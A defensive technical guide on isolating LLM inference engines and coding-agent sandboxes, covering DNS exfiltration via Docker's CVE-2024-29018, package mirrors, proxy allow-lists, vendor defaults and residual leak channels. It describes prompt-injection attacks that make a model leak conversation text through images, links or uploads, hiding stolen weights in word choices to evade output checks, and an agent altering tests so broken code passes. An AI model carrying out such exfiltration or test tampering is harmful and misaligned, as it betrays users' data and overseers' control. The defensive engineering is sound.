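A resolver can answer from its cache if it has recently looked up the same name. A name nobody has looked up before isn't in any cache, so the query goes to the authoritative server, whose owner can record it. OSV's *Moby's external DNS requests from 'internal' networks could lead to data exfiltration* gives the example of a lookup for `this-is-a-secret.evil.example`, which delivers `this-is-a-secret` to whoever runs the server for evil.example.

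A DNS answer can also bring data in. It normally contains an address, but some record types contain free text, so an open resolver weakens a boundary meant to keep payloads out.

### CVE-2024-29018

Docker's internal networks were supposed to stop this at step 3. The embedded resolver normally forwards a query from the container's own network namespace, so the query has the same access as the container's other traffic. If the host's DNS server is at 192.168.1.1, for example, a container on an internal network has no route to it and the lookup fails. The container can still resolve only the names of other containers.

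If a host's resolver listens on a loopback address such as 127.0.0.53, containers can't reach it directly, whether or not they are isolated. Inside a container, that address refers to the container itself, where no resolver is listening. Docker's developers therefore made the daemon detect loopback resolver addresses and forward lookups from the host's network namespace.

The Docker daemon also passed name lookups from containers on internal networks to systemd-resolved on the host, which forwarded them to the internet like any other lookup by the host. The missing default route and Docker's firewall rules didn't stop this because they apply to packets from the container, and the daemon sent these packets from the host. A rule in `DOCKER-USER` wouldn't have helped, because that chain applies only to packets the host forwards between networks.

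Docker Desktop, the version for laptops and workstations, wasn't affected. Its resolver always runs on a private address instead of a loopback one, so the daemon didn't need to switch namespaces. A developer could therefore have seen outside lookups fail on a laptop, then deployed the same Compose file to a Linux server where they succeeded.

The flaw is rated medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10. Its impact on confidentiality is high, but the attack is considered difficult because the attacker must already control a container and own a domain. An operator who wants prompts to stay secret even if the engine is compromised is already planning for an attacker who controls a container, and a domain costs a few dollars.

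### Which versions have the fix

Docker (2024) released the fix in version 25.0.5 on 19 March and in 26.0.0 a day later. OSV lists 23.0.11 as the fixed version for the older 23.0 line.

The CVE record, as reproduced in Ubuntu's entry for CVE-2024-29018, lists the fixed version as 25.0.4 instead of 25.0.5, apparently in error. Docker's notes for 25.0.4 don't mention the fix, and Go's *Vulnerability Report* lists versions from 25.0.0 to before 25.0.5 as affected. A scanner that relies on the CVE record could pass a machine running 25.0.4 that still leaks.

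The 24.0 line is harder to judge because it falls between the ranges of affected versions in OSV's entry. Docker's notes for that line end with 24.0.9, which came out seven weeks before the fix. Mageia Linux's maintainers couldn't determine whether 24.0.5 was affected, so they moved their users to 25.0.7 (*Updated docker packages fix security vulnerability*, 2025). Treating all of 24.0 as vulnerable is the cautious choice.

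Distributions also add fixes to older versions without changing the main version number. Ubuntu's fixed package for 18.04, for example, is still numbered 20.10.21, with a longer suffix. On such a system, the operator has to compare the full package version with the distribution's list of fixed versions.

An operator who can't upgrade can set the container's DNS server with `--dns`, which makes the embedded resolver send all outside lookups from the container's namespace. This works even with a loopback address, because Snider (2023) changed Docker to look for a user-supplied loopback server only inside the container. With `--dns 127.0.0.1`, outside lookups fail because nothing is listening on the port they go to, but the names of other containers still resolve.

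### What the fix doesn't cover

The fix applies only to a container whose networks are all internal. In the Compose example with an engine and an nginx proxy, the proxy is also on an ordinary network, so the daemon still forwards its lookups. On a host with a loopback resolver, those questions leave through the host's namespace and bypass the `DOCKER-USER` rule that blocks the proxy's other outgoing connections. An attacker who moved from the engine into nginx would have this channel. One line in the proxy's entry closes it:

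```
    dns: ["127.0.0.1"]
```

nginx can still find the engine by name, because the embedded resolver answers that question itself.

A container on an internal network can also query a resolver on the host directly, at the gateway address, if a program such as dnsmasq listens on all of the host's addresses. The resolver will then forward the query to the internet. Isolated gateway mode, or a firewall rule that blocks connections from the internal network to the host, prevents this.

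### The promise of complete isolation

Docker's *IPvlan network driver* says that `--internal` will "completely isolate containers on a network from any communications external to that network". Docker's developers first treated the forwarding of name lookups as an ordinary bug and proposed a fix in public. According to OSV, a security advisory became necessary because Docker's documentation had promised operators this isolation and the software didn't provide it.

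The sentence was still there in April 2026. It is more accurate since the fix, but it is too strong for a bridge network, because containers there can reach the host at the gateway address by default. OSV's description of internal networks includes that exception.

An operator can isolate an IPvlan or Macvlan network by creating it without a parent interface, the host's network card that would otherwise connect it to the outside. Containers on such a network could still use outside resolvers until a further fix in Docker 26.0.1 (Docker, 2024).

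### How much data could leave

A DNS name can be at most 255 bytes long. The domain itself takes up some of that length, and encoding data in the limited set of usable characters makes the data longer, so 150 bytes of data per lookup is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, sending a prompt of 3,000 bytes, or about 500 English words, takes 20 lookups. Sending a 59 GiB weight file, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, takes about 420 million.

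| Limit on lookups | Time to leak the prompt | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 0.2 seconds | 49 days |
| 1 a second | 20 seconds | 13 years |
| 1 a minute | 20 minutes | 800 years |

Limiting the rate of name lookups can protect a large weight file. At 100 lookups a second, stealing the file would take hundreds of millions of unusual lookups over a period of weeks, giving an operator time to notice. A limit of one lookup a second would make the theft impractical.

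A prompt can leave in 20 lookups. Many ordinary programs make that many within a few minutes, so any limit strict enough to stop the prompt would also stop them. A password or an access key fits in a single lookup. These conclusions don't depend much on the figure of 150 bytes per lookup. At 50 bytes, the prompt would still need only 60 lookups.

Adapters fall in between. A company may have trained one on its own documents. A 100 MB adapter would take less than two hours to send at 100 lookups a second, or about eight days at one a second. The lookup limit should also apply to the whole host, since ten containers with separate limits can send ten times as much.

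### Two gaps at OpenAI

Two OpenAI environments that run code needed the same control over DNS lookups as an inference engine's container, but had gaps in it. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that the restrictions on outgoing connections in ChatGPT's code environment didn't adequately cover DNS, and that OpenAI had fully deployed a fix by 20 February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI found a gap in DNS control in a training sandbox. It added blocks at two independent layers, restricted lookups to listed domains and record types, and began introducing detection of abnormal DNS activity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

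### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What can still leave in a lookup | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| No resolver | Nothing | All lookups, including those for other containers |
| Fixed host entries | Nothing, provided the resolver is also cut off | Connections to a service whose address has changed |
| A resolver that knows only local names | Nothing beyond the local network | Every outside name |
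| An allow-list of domains | Text in names under the listed domains | Unlisted names, including any site to which a listed one redirects |
| Logging alone | Everything | Nothing |

An engine that serves users through a Unix socket doesn't need to look up names, so it is best to run it without a resolver, which Docker's `--network none` option allows.

An engine that runs directly on the host needs an extra step, even with `PrivateNetwork=yes`. On some distributions, including Fedora, programs can send lookups to systemd-resolved through a Unix socket file. Such files work across network namespaces, so the host may make the lookup for an engine that has no network interface. The caching service nscd and the system message bus, D-Bus, can provide similar paths. The operator can hide all of them in the service's configuration file:

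```
InaccessiblePaths=-/run/systemd/resolve -/run/nscd -/run/dbus
```

The minus signs make systemd ignore any path that doesn't exist. A container has its own file system, so it doesn't have this problem unless someone mounts one of these directories into it.

Fixed host entries are lines in a container's `/etc/hosts` file that pair a name with an address. They suit a sandbox that needs only one or two services, such as a package mirror. The operator adds them with `--add-host`, or `extra_hosts` in Compose, because Docker doesn't copy the host's custom entries into containers. A program normally reads this file first and queries the resolver for any name not listed there. The entries alone don't block those other lookups, so the operator also has to cut off the resolver, for example with `--dns 127.0.0.1`. Neither `--add-host` nor `--dns` works for a helper container that shares another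 container's network interfaces.

Once an installation has many internal services, a local resolver is easier to maintain than a list in every container. On a fixed version of Docker, the embedded resolver already does this job for containers that are only on internal networks. For other internal names, an operator can run dnsmasq in a container on the internal network:

```
no-resolv
local=/llm.internal/
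address=/mirror.llm.internal/172.20.0.10
```

The first line stops dnsmasq from reading a list of outside servers, so it has nowhere to forward a query unless the configuration names a server elsewhere. This container shouldn't also be on an ordinary network.

Docker's first fix broke this arrangement by also blocking queries to a DNS server inside the internal network. Docker (2024) restored those queries in version 26.1.3. GitHub's *Forward DNS requests into --internal networks* explains that the daemon now drops only queries it would have to forward from the host's namespace, so outside servers remain unreachable.

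An allow-list is for a sandbox that needs to look up outside names. A program can't put a prompt into a lookup if the list permits only the exact name `files.example.com`, but if it permits everything under example.com, any text in front of the domain still goes to that domain's DNS server. Many filters permit whole domains by default. In dnsmasq, the setting `server=/example.com/192.0.2.53` forwards lookups for example.com and every name below it to the server at 192.0.2.53. Permitting a whole domain is especially risky when it belongs to a cloud or hosting company, because customers can sometimes run the DNS server for their own part of it.

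Restricting record types, as OpenAI did, mainly limits what data DNS responses can carry back. A sandbox that only needs addresses doesn't need text records, though some programs use these or other types to find services. The firewall also has to block DNS traffic to every server except the filtering resolver, or a program can query another server. Lookups inside encrypted web traffic don't use the normal DNS port, so the filter on web destinations has to block them.

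If the sandbox reaches the outside only through a web proxy, it may not need a DNS allow-list. The proxy usually looks up the destination's name itself, so the sandbox needs only the proxy's address, and the proxy can refuse an unlisted site before looking it up.

Logging lookups doesn't break anything, but it doesn't stop data from leaving, since twenty lookups can finish long before anyone reads an alert. It is most useful on a system that should make no outside lookups, where even one is worth investigating. On other systems, an operator can look for long names, unusual record types and large numbers of different names under one domain.

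Lookups have to be logged where their source is still visible. When the Docker daemon forwards lookups from the host's namespace, they all reach the host's resolver with the host as their source, so a log kept there doesn't show which container made them. The log also needs the same protection as the prompts, because a record of a successful leak contains the leaked text.

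## How is an agent kept from downloading code and packages?

To keep an agent from downloading code, the operator has to restrict the tool sandbox itself, because a sandbox with its own internet connection can still reach the internet when the inference engine is isolated.

Some operators try to prevent downloads by forbidding commands, for example by removing pip or refusing any command that contains `curl`. This stops only an agent that doesn't look for another way, because any programming language can open a network connection in a few lines, and a permitted command such as `make` can start other programs. Anthropic says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, permission rules check a command's text before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

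There are four practical ways to restrict the sandbox's network, from strictest to loosest: no network access, network access only during set-up, a package mirror, and a proxy with an allow-list.

### No network

With `--network none` in Docker, or an empty network namespace, the sandbox has only a loopback interface. The agent's software runs outside the sandbox, sends commands in with `docker exec` and reads the output, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the engine either. Docker's control socket has to stay outside the sandbox, because a process that can use it can take over the host.

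Full network isolation stops every download, but it also blocks a good deal of legitimate work. According to Moltis' *Trusted Network Mode*, full isolation is the default and safest option in the Moltis agent software, but it breaks any task that has to install packages, fetch data or call an API. An operator can avoid many of these failures by installing packages beforehand.

Suppose a Python project uses nine packages directly, and those need another 31, which makes 40 dependencies. On a connected machine, a developer lists the nine in `requirements.in` and runs two commands:

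```
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d wheels
```

The first command finds compatible versions of all 40 packages and writes them to `requirements.txt` with a SHA-256 hash for each permitted file. The second downloads the files and rejects any that don't match a listed hash. The `--only-binary` option limits pip to wheels, which are ready-built packages that it can unpack without running their code. A source package, by contrast, can run its own build script during installation.

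Wheels can differ by Python version and processor type, so the developer should run both commands in the base image that the sandbox will use. As with model files, a matching hash doesn't show that a package is harmless, but a list of 40 names is short enough for someone to read.

The developer then builds the sandbox's image from those files:

```
FROM PYTHON_IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST
COPY requirements.txt wheels/ /opt/wheels/
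RUN pip install --no-index --find-links /opt/wheels \
    --require-hashes -r /opt/wheels/requirements.txt
ENV PIP_NO_INDEX=1
```

The `--no-index` option keeps pip away from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Building with `docker build --network none` is a useful check, because a missing file then causes an error at this stage instead of in the middle of the agent's work. The image moves to the isolated machine in the same way as model weights, and the operator starts it without a network:

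```
docker run -d --name sandbox --network none \
    --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
    -v "$PWD":/work -w /work SANDBOX_IMAGE sleep infinity
```

The agent can now edit the project, run its tests and import any of the 40 packages.

### The forty-first package

Halfway through the task, the agent decides to use httpx, a library for making web requests, and runs `pip install httpx`. Because the image sets `PIP_NO_INDEX=1`, pip fails at once. Without that setting, pip would try to look up pypi.org and retry several times before failing. Either way, pip reports that it found no matching distribution, which sounds as if the package doesn't exist. An agent that takes this literally may waste many steps trying other package names. The operator can prevent most of this by saying in the agent's instructions that the sandbox is offline and that a person has to add new packages.

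The agent may manage without httpx, since Python has a simpler web library built in. If it needs the package, it has to stop and ask. A person then checks the name, because models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist and an attacker can register those names. If the request is reasonable, the developer adds httpx to `requirements.in`, repeats the two commands and rebuilds the image. The new list may include several new packages, because httpx needs httpcore, which needs h11. It may also change the version of one of the original 40, so the tests have to run again. The agent's work survives the change of container because `/work` is a directory on the host.

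This might take ten minutes if the developer is at their desk, but an agent running overnight would have to wait until morning. Delays like that are the main reason operators choose a looser arrangement.

### A network during set-up only

A set-up script can install packages while the sandbox is online, and the sandbox is then disconnected before the agent starts. Codex cloud, which runs OpenAI's coding agent in the company's own containers, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts have full internet access, while the agent has none by default. Codex also removes configured secrets before the agent phase, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A set-up script can therefore use a password for a private package registry without the agent ever having it.

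On a Docker host, it is cleaner to run the set-up script as part of an image build and start a new container from that image with `--network none` than to disconnect the original container from its network after set-up. Any background process that the script started in the original container would still be running when the agent started.

While the agent works, this blocks downloads as completely as having no network, and the forty-first package fails in the same way. During set-up, however, a script that runs `pip install` without versions or hashes installs whatever the registry offers that day, and a malicious package would run in a container that has both internet access and secrets. The script can install from the hash-locked list in the example instead.

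The agent can edit the dependency list, and often the set-up script, because they are part of the project. The next set-up will download any package the agent adds to the list, unless a person has to approve the change first. The operator can also keep the set-up script where the agent can't write to it.

### A package mirror

The sandbox can share an internal network with a package mirror and have no route to anything else. A setting such as `PIP_INDEX_URL=https://mirror.llm.internal/simple` directs pip to the mirror. If the mirror has httpx, the agent can install it in seconds.

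Limiting an agent to a package mirror blocks all other downloads, including those from web APIs, dataset hosts and outside code repositories, so work that needs them can't be done. Some packages also fail because they download more files after installation. For example, Playwright, a tool for testing web pages, installs from PyPI but then fetches its browsers from another site.

If the mirror also holds the company's private packages, it should be pip's only index. If `PIP_EXTRA_INDEX_URL` adds a public index, pip gives neither index priority, so it can install a stranger's public package instead of the private one if the public package has the same name and a higher version number.

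A package mirror either fetches each package from the public registry when somebody first asks for it and keeps a copy, or holds a fixed snapshot that an operator imported.

| | Fetches on demand | Fixed snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror's own internet connection | Needs a path to the registry | Needs none |
| A package nobody has used before | Installs at once | Waits for the next import |
| A malicious release published this morning | Can reach the sandbox today | Can't arrive before the next import |
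| A security fix published this morning | Available today | Waits for the next import |
| What a request reveals outside | The package name, when the mirror has no copy | Nothing |

A full copy of PyPI would take tens of terabytes, so a snapshot normally holds only the few hundred packages that a company's projects use. Some on-demand mirrors can block releases less than, say, a week old, which gives people time to discover malicious ones. But an on-demand mirror still needs an internet connection, which is the more serious problem.

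OpenAI (2026) let its otherwise isolated test agents use a package cache, and in July 2026 a flaw in that cache gave those agents a way to reach the internet. The company's controls had blocked direct internet access but not indirect access through shared services. It has since barred high-risk workloads from both kinds of access.

OpenAI had sensible reasons for using internal mirrors, which let agents install necessary packages with less direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the cache itself had internet access so that it could download packages. Any server that accepts requests from the sandbox and also connects to the internet is part of the isolation boundary. A package server is poorly suited to this role because it is large and handles many file formats.

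If packages come from a fixed snapshot on a server without an internet route, an agent that took over the server still couldn't reach the internet through it. If the packages must stay current, the operator can use two servers. One fetches and checks packages outside the boundary, and the other serves them inside, with approved files moving only inward. A separate firewall should enforce these limits, so that a flaw in the package software can't remove them. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

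The sandbox should have only read access to the mirror. If sandboxes can upload files to the mirror, two sandboxes that are supposed to be separate can use it to exchange data. JFrog, which makes the cache software, advises operators in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) to "assume that any accessible resource will be found and used". JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory with version 7.161, but operators who host their own copy have to install the update themselves.

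### A proxy with an allow-list

The loosest of the four arrangements lets the sandbox reach some internet sites through a proxy that checks each destination's name. For `pip install httpx`, it works like this:

1. The sandbox has no route to the internet. Its `HTTPS_PROXY` variable holds the address of a proxy on the same internal network.
2. pip connects to the proxy and asks for a connection to pypi.org on port 443.
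3. The proxy looks for pypi.org on its list. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses, and nothing leaves.
4. If the name is there, the proxy finds its address, connects and passes encrypted data in both directions.
5. pip learns from pypi.org where the package file is and makes another request, this time for files.pythonhosted.org. That name needs its own entry.

In Squid, a widely used proxy, the rules for this project are short:

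```
http_port 3128
acl packages dstdomain -n pypi.org files.pythonhosted.org
acl https port 443
acl tunnel method CONNECT
http_access allow tunnel packages https
http_access deny all
```

Without a leading dot, each name matches only itself, not its subdomains. The `-n` option stops Squid from looking up a name when a program asks for a numeric address, because the address's owner controls the answer to that lookup.

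Programs that support the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable use it to find the proxy, but the variable doesn't block anything. A program that ignores it still can't connect to anything outside, because there is no direct route. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox works the same way, with a Unix socket between the sandbox and the proxy. This also prevents some legitimate work. In Claude Code's sandbox, curl, npm and git over HTTPS can reach permitted hosts, but plain SSH, most database drivers and anything that uses UDP can't.

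The proxy should also check which address a permitted domain name resolves to, because the domain's owner could point it at a machine inside the company. Codex has an optional proxy that refuses names that resolve to local or private addresses. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the name can resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. It recommends adding a second control at a lower layer. A firewall rule that blocks the proxy from reaching internal addresses would serve as that control.

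GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes an open-source tool that combines Squid with rules in Docker's `DOCKER-USER` chain and logs permitted and refused requests. An operator can start with a very short allowlist and use the logged refusals to decide what to add.

### Weaknesses of allow-lists

An allow-list permits sites, and many sites that developers need, including PyPI, npm (the JavaScript package registry), GitHub and Hugging Face, let anyone publish files. A sandbox with access to huggingface.co could have downloaded the fake OpenAI repository that CipherWatch reported, which Hugging Face removed only after HiddenLayer's report. But the allow-list would probably have blocked what the repository's loader then downloaded, because that came from a different site.

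When a permitted site redirects a program to another host, the program has to send a new request through the proxy, which blocks it if the new host isn't on the allowlist. This is safe, but it breaks ordinary downloads. For example, files attached to a GitHub release come from a host under githubusercontent.com, so the operator has to add that domain too. An on-demand mirror or page-fetching tool that follows redirects for the sandbox can bypass the allowlist, as vLLM's media fetching can, so it has to check every address in the redirect chain.

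Permitted sites may also accept uploads. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue with hidden instructions that lead Codex to send data from the repository to an outsider's server. An allow-list that omits that server would block the transfer, but GitHub also accepts text and files from anyone with an account. Removing the user's GitHub password from the sandbox doesn't fully solve this, because hostile instructions can include the attacker's credentials.

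Codex cloud has an option that limits requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, although a GET request can still contain some data in its address. The Squid proxy above can't apply such a rule to encrypted traffic, because it can read only the host's name and the port. To check the method, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, and the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then read everything, including passwords, so it needs as much protection as the data.

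Anthropic gives another reason to decrypt traffic. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the host name that the program supplies, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a blocked host by supplying a permitted name. A proxy that decrypts the request can compare the supplied name with the one inside the request.

Many operators accept a preset list instead of writing their own, and the preset may permit far more than the project needs. The Python project needs two host names, while OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex cloud has 71 entries, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. *Internet Access*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Kiro, describes a similar preset that includes amazonaws.com, a domain under which Amazon's customers store their own files. The security firm PromptArmor claims in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*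 that OpenAI's preset leaves several ways for data to get out and that attacks demonstrated by researchers still work. The first claim is easy to believe because several sites on the list accept uploads from anyone with an account.

### What agent products permit by default

Agent products differ considerably in what they permit by default. The table is based on the companies' own documentation as of autumn 2026. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw and other agents in a sandbox.

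| Product | Network access for the agent's commands | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Unrestricted, because its sandbox is off | With the sandbox on, Claude Code asks before a command reaches a new host |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other listed sites | The operator can choose another access level |
| Codex on a user's machine | None | The user can approve a command that needs the network |
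| Codex in the cloud | None while the agent works | Set-up scripts have full access |
| NemoClaw | Listed services, with several package registries | The operator can approve others while the agent runs |

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox isn't enough to guarantee that it runs. If a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, and a command that fails inside can run again outside it, usually after someone approves. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives organisations a configuration that closes both gaps:

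```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts instead of asking the user. The sandbox still covers only shell commands. Claude Code's page-fetching tool follows separate rules, and local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent more tools, run with the user's full access. To restrict those as well, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. In the cloud version, an operator who wants to prevent downloads has to change the default access level, which Anthropic calls "Trusted".

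Codex on a user's machine is stricter by default, but setting `network_access = true` gives commands unrestricted network access unless the user also turns on the separate `network_proxy` feature. Web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains by default, so text from the web can reach the agent even when its commands have no network access. Setting `web_search = "disabled"` stops this.

NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes NemoClaw's policy as "deny-by-default", which is true of the baseline, but the set-up program's default tier, Balanced, adds access to npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and several other services. Someone who accepts every default therefore gets an agent that can install packages. The Restricted tier leaves these services out. The Personal tier lets the agent connect to nearly any host on ports 80 and 443 without asking.

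NemoClaw's rules can specify the program, HTTP method and path as well as the domain. The baseline policy for OpenClaw lets only OpenClaw's own program reach the npm registry, and normally only to read from it. The baseline varies by agent and changes over time. For Deep Agents, another agent that NemoClaw can run, the baseline in that agent's edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* includes PyPI and full access to github.com. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) listed GitHub and Telegram among the default destinations, but the current OpenClaw baseline includes neither. An operator can print the policy in force with `nemoclaw <sandbox-name> policy get`.

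NVIDIA also makes two broader claims but offers no test results for either. *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator’s Private Network?* (2026) claims that with three layers active, there is "no code path" by which requests to the model can reach outside services, even after a misconfiguration. However, a misconfiguration could turn off one of those layers. *What Is the Best Open-Source Runtime for Running AI Assistants* (2026) claims that NemoClaw supports air-gapped networks.

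GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool, not MCP servers or set-up steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. The names of settings aren't much help in comparing products. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" setting for Docker's agent sandboxes that permits package managers and code-hosting sites, so an operator who wants no downloads needs "Locked Down".

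### Harmful code without a download

An agent without a network can still write harmful code itself, and a Python interpreter is enough to run it. That code could delete the project or change the tests so that broken code passes. A model may also be able to write a working substitute for a small library from memory, so blocking a package doesn't necessarily keep its functions out of the sandbox.

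The agent can also use anything in the files it receives. A large repository often contains copies of third-party libraries and old installation scripts, and sometimes a forgotten password. Its documentation may contain hidden instructions. The operator can reduce these risks by removing secrets and then mounting only the directories the task needs.

Code written in the sandbox may later run on a machine that has internet access. If the agent adds a package to `requirements.in` and a developer accepts the change, the developer's laptop or the company's build server will download it. Other programs run some files automatically. Git runs scripts in `.git/hooks`, and a shell reads `.bashrc` when it starts. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to these files by default. In a home-made Docker sandbox like the one above, the operator can give the agent a copy of the project and have someone review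 the changes before copying them back.

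## What else can carry data across the boundary?

After an operator has dealt with name lookups and the gateway address, the engine still sends answers to people, writes logs, and shares a GPU and a kernel with other programs. Each of these is a residual channel, a path by which data can still cross the boundary. To use most of them, an attacker also needs a second weakness elsewhere.

| Path | What can cross | What an attacker needs |
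|---|---|---|
| Links and images in an answer | Text from the conversation | A document that the model reads, and a client with internet access |
| The answer itself | Prompts, and weights more slowly | Control of the engine, and someone who collects its answers |
| Shared directories | Files of any size | Control of the engine, and a host program that passes files on |
| Logs and metrics | Text and numbers | Access to the place where they end up |
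| Docker's control socket | Everything on the host | Control of any container that has the socket |
| GPU device files | Other teams' prompts | Control of one engine, and a flaw in the GPU driver |
| RDMA adapters and virtual-machine sockets | Network traffic | Control of the engine, and a program at the other end |
| The shared kernel | Everything on the host | Control of a container, and a kernel flaw |

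### Links and images in an answer

An attacker can cause one of these leaks without controlling the engine. Suppose a user asks the model to summarise a document from outside the company, and the document contains hidden instructions. If the model follows them, its answer can include an image whose web address contains text from the conversation. The engine has no network interface, but the user's browser probably has internet access. When the chat page displays the answer, the browser requests the image, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the text. Microsoft (2025) lists this among the techniques demonstrated against real products.

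A link can also carry data out once somebody clicks it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the browser sends the site the whole address, and that websites commonly log requested addresses. Many web servers accept addresses several thousand characters long, so a single request can carry a prompt that would take 20 name lookups to send.

A link in a chat message can leak data without anyone clicking it. Willison (2024) notes that Slack and Discord fetch any link in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor lists the agent OpenClaw, used through Telegram, as exposed by default. A program that posts answers to Slack can prevent the previews by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false`.

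Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents makes this attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. Microsoft therefore prefers controls that block a given route whatever the model writes. After a researcher reported a leak through images in one of its products, the company blocked that route and looked for variants.

For a chat page, the operator can do this with a content security policy, a header that tells the browser which sites a page may load things from. nginx can add one to every response:

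```
add_header Content-Security-Policy
    "default-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' data: blob:" always;
```

In this policy, `'self'` means the server that supplied the page, so the browser requests images only from that server. Outside images no longer appear, and some chat pages need further entries in the policy to work. Every site added needs the same scrutiny as a site on a sandbox's allow-list. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of a flaw that researchers reported to Microsoft, describes a policy that still permitted a service through which data could leave, and recommends stricter filtering of the model's output.

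A policy like this doesn't stop a user from following a link. The chat page can show addresses as plain text or ask for confirmation before opening them. OpenAI's Safe Url checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either shows the information to the user for approval or blocks the request. Confirmation prompts are somewhat inconvenient, and people who see many of them may stop reading them. The header also has no effect outside browsers, so a code editor or mail program that displays answers needs its own setting.

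Synacktiv's design has a further weakness if an attacker controls the engine, because llama.cpp supplies the chat page as well as the answers. The attacker could add a script to the page, which would run in every user's browser. The policy would stop the script from fetching files elsewhere, but the script could still send the browser to a new page with the stolen text in its address. To prevent this, the operator can have nginx serve a clean saved copy of the chat page, but must then replace that copy at each upgrade. The engine could also answer with a redirect that leads a client to resend the prompt to an outside site, a problem that the line `proxy_hide_header Location;` deals with.

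### How much an answer can hold

An attacker who controls the engine can use the answers themselves to carry data, because the engine chooses every token. gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Choosing one token from that many conveys at most log₂(201,088), or about 17.6 bits. Senges measured 217.7 tokens a second on Synacktiv's server, which gives:

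217.7 × 17.6 ≈ 3,840 bits, or 480 bytes, a second

The weights take up 59.02 GiB, about 63.4 billion bytes. Sending them out at 480 bytes a second would take about 4.2 years, while a 3,000-byte prompt would take about six seconds.

The figure of 4.2 years is for one stream of tokens at full speed. Synacktiv's engine answers four requests at once, which slows each one but normally raises the total output. Servers with the same model can also each send a different part of the file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At Synacktiv's speed, that would take under four hours, which is a problem for a large provider but not for a company with one server.

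To get data out through the model's answers, an attacker also has to read them. On a public service, the attacker can do this as a customer. At Synacktiv, every answer goes to an employee, so the attacker would need a dishonest employee, a hacked laptop, or text that staff later publish.

### Limits at the proxy

A compromised engine can skip the model and copy bytes from the weight file straight into the response, as fast as the connection allows. Over an ordinary gigabit network, sending 59 GiB takes about eight and a half minutes. The 4.2-year limit therefore holds only if something outside the engine enforces it.

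nginx can slow each response and limit how many it handles at once:

```
limit_conn_zone $server_name zone=llm:1m;
server {
  limit_conn llm 4;
  limit_rate 64k;
  ...
}
```

These lines limit each response to 64 KiB a second and the number of simultaneous requests to four. A much lower speed limit would slow down legitimate answers, because an engine that streams its output sends each token in a message of perhaps 250 bytes, and 217.7 of those a second come to about 54 KB. At 64 KiB a second, copying the weights out would take 11 days over one connection and less than three days over four. That is a large improvement on eight minutes but far short of 4.2 years. The request limit also means that a fifth simultaneous user gets an error instead of a place in the engine's queue.

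To get closer to the token limit, the operator needs a gateway program that extracts the text from each message and builds a new message around it. Headers, unused fields and padding from the engine then never reach the client. If the gateway limits the text to 1,000 bytes a second on each connection, about the speed of normal English output on this server, sending out the weights would take two years over one connection or six months over four. The drawback is that the operator has to maintain another program, which must process whatever a compromised engine sends it.

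Limiting the total amount of text sent out each day also helps. If 100 employees each receive 50 answers of 4,000 characters a day, the gateway passes about 20 MB of text. At that rate, copying out the weights would take almost nine years, and a sudden jump to several times the usual volume would be easy to notice. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth with Claude Opus 4. It called the controls preliminary and said it expected to reach rates low enough to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult.

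As with name lookups, none of these limits protects a prompt, since 3,000 bytes fit inside one ordinary answer.

### Checking answers on a second server

An attacker can make the engine hide data in a readable answer by choosing between words that would both fit. Any user would notice data sent as random tokens, because the answer would be gibberish. An answer with data hidden in its word choices reads normally, so filters for strange-looking text miss it.

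Rinberg and colleagues propose that a trusted second server rerun a random sample of logged requests and compare the tokens. An engine picks each token according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers derived from a starting value called the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. The second server processes a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it again.

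The comparison isn't exact, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a small difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. A hidden message has to fit within that variation. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check reduces what an attacker can send by a factor of more than 200. Leaking a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

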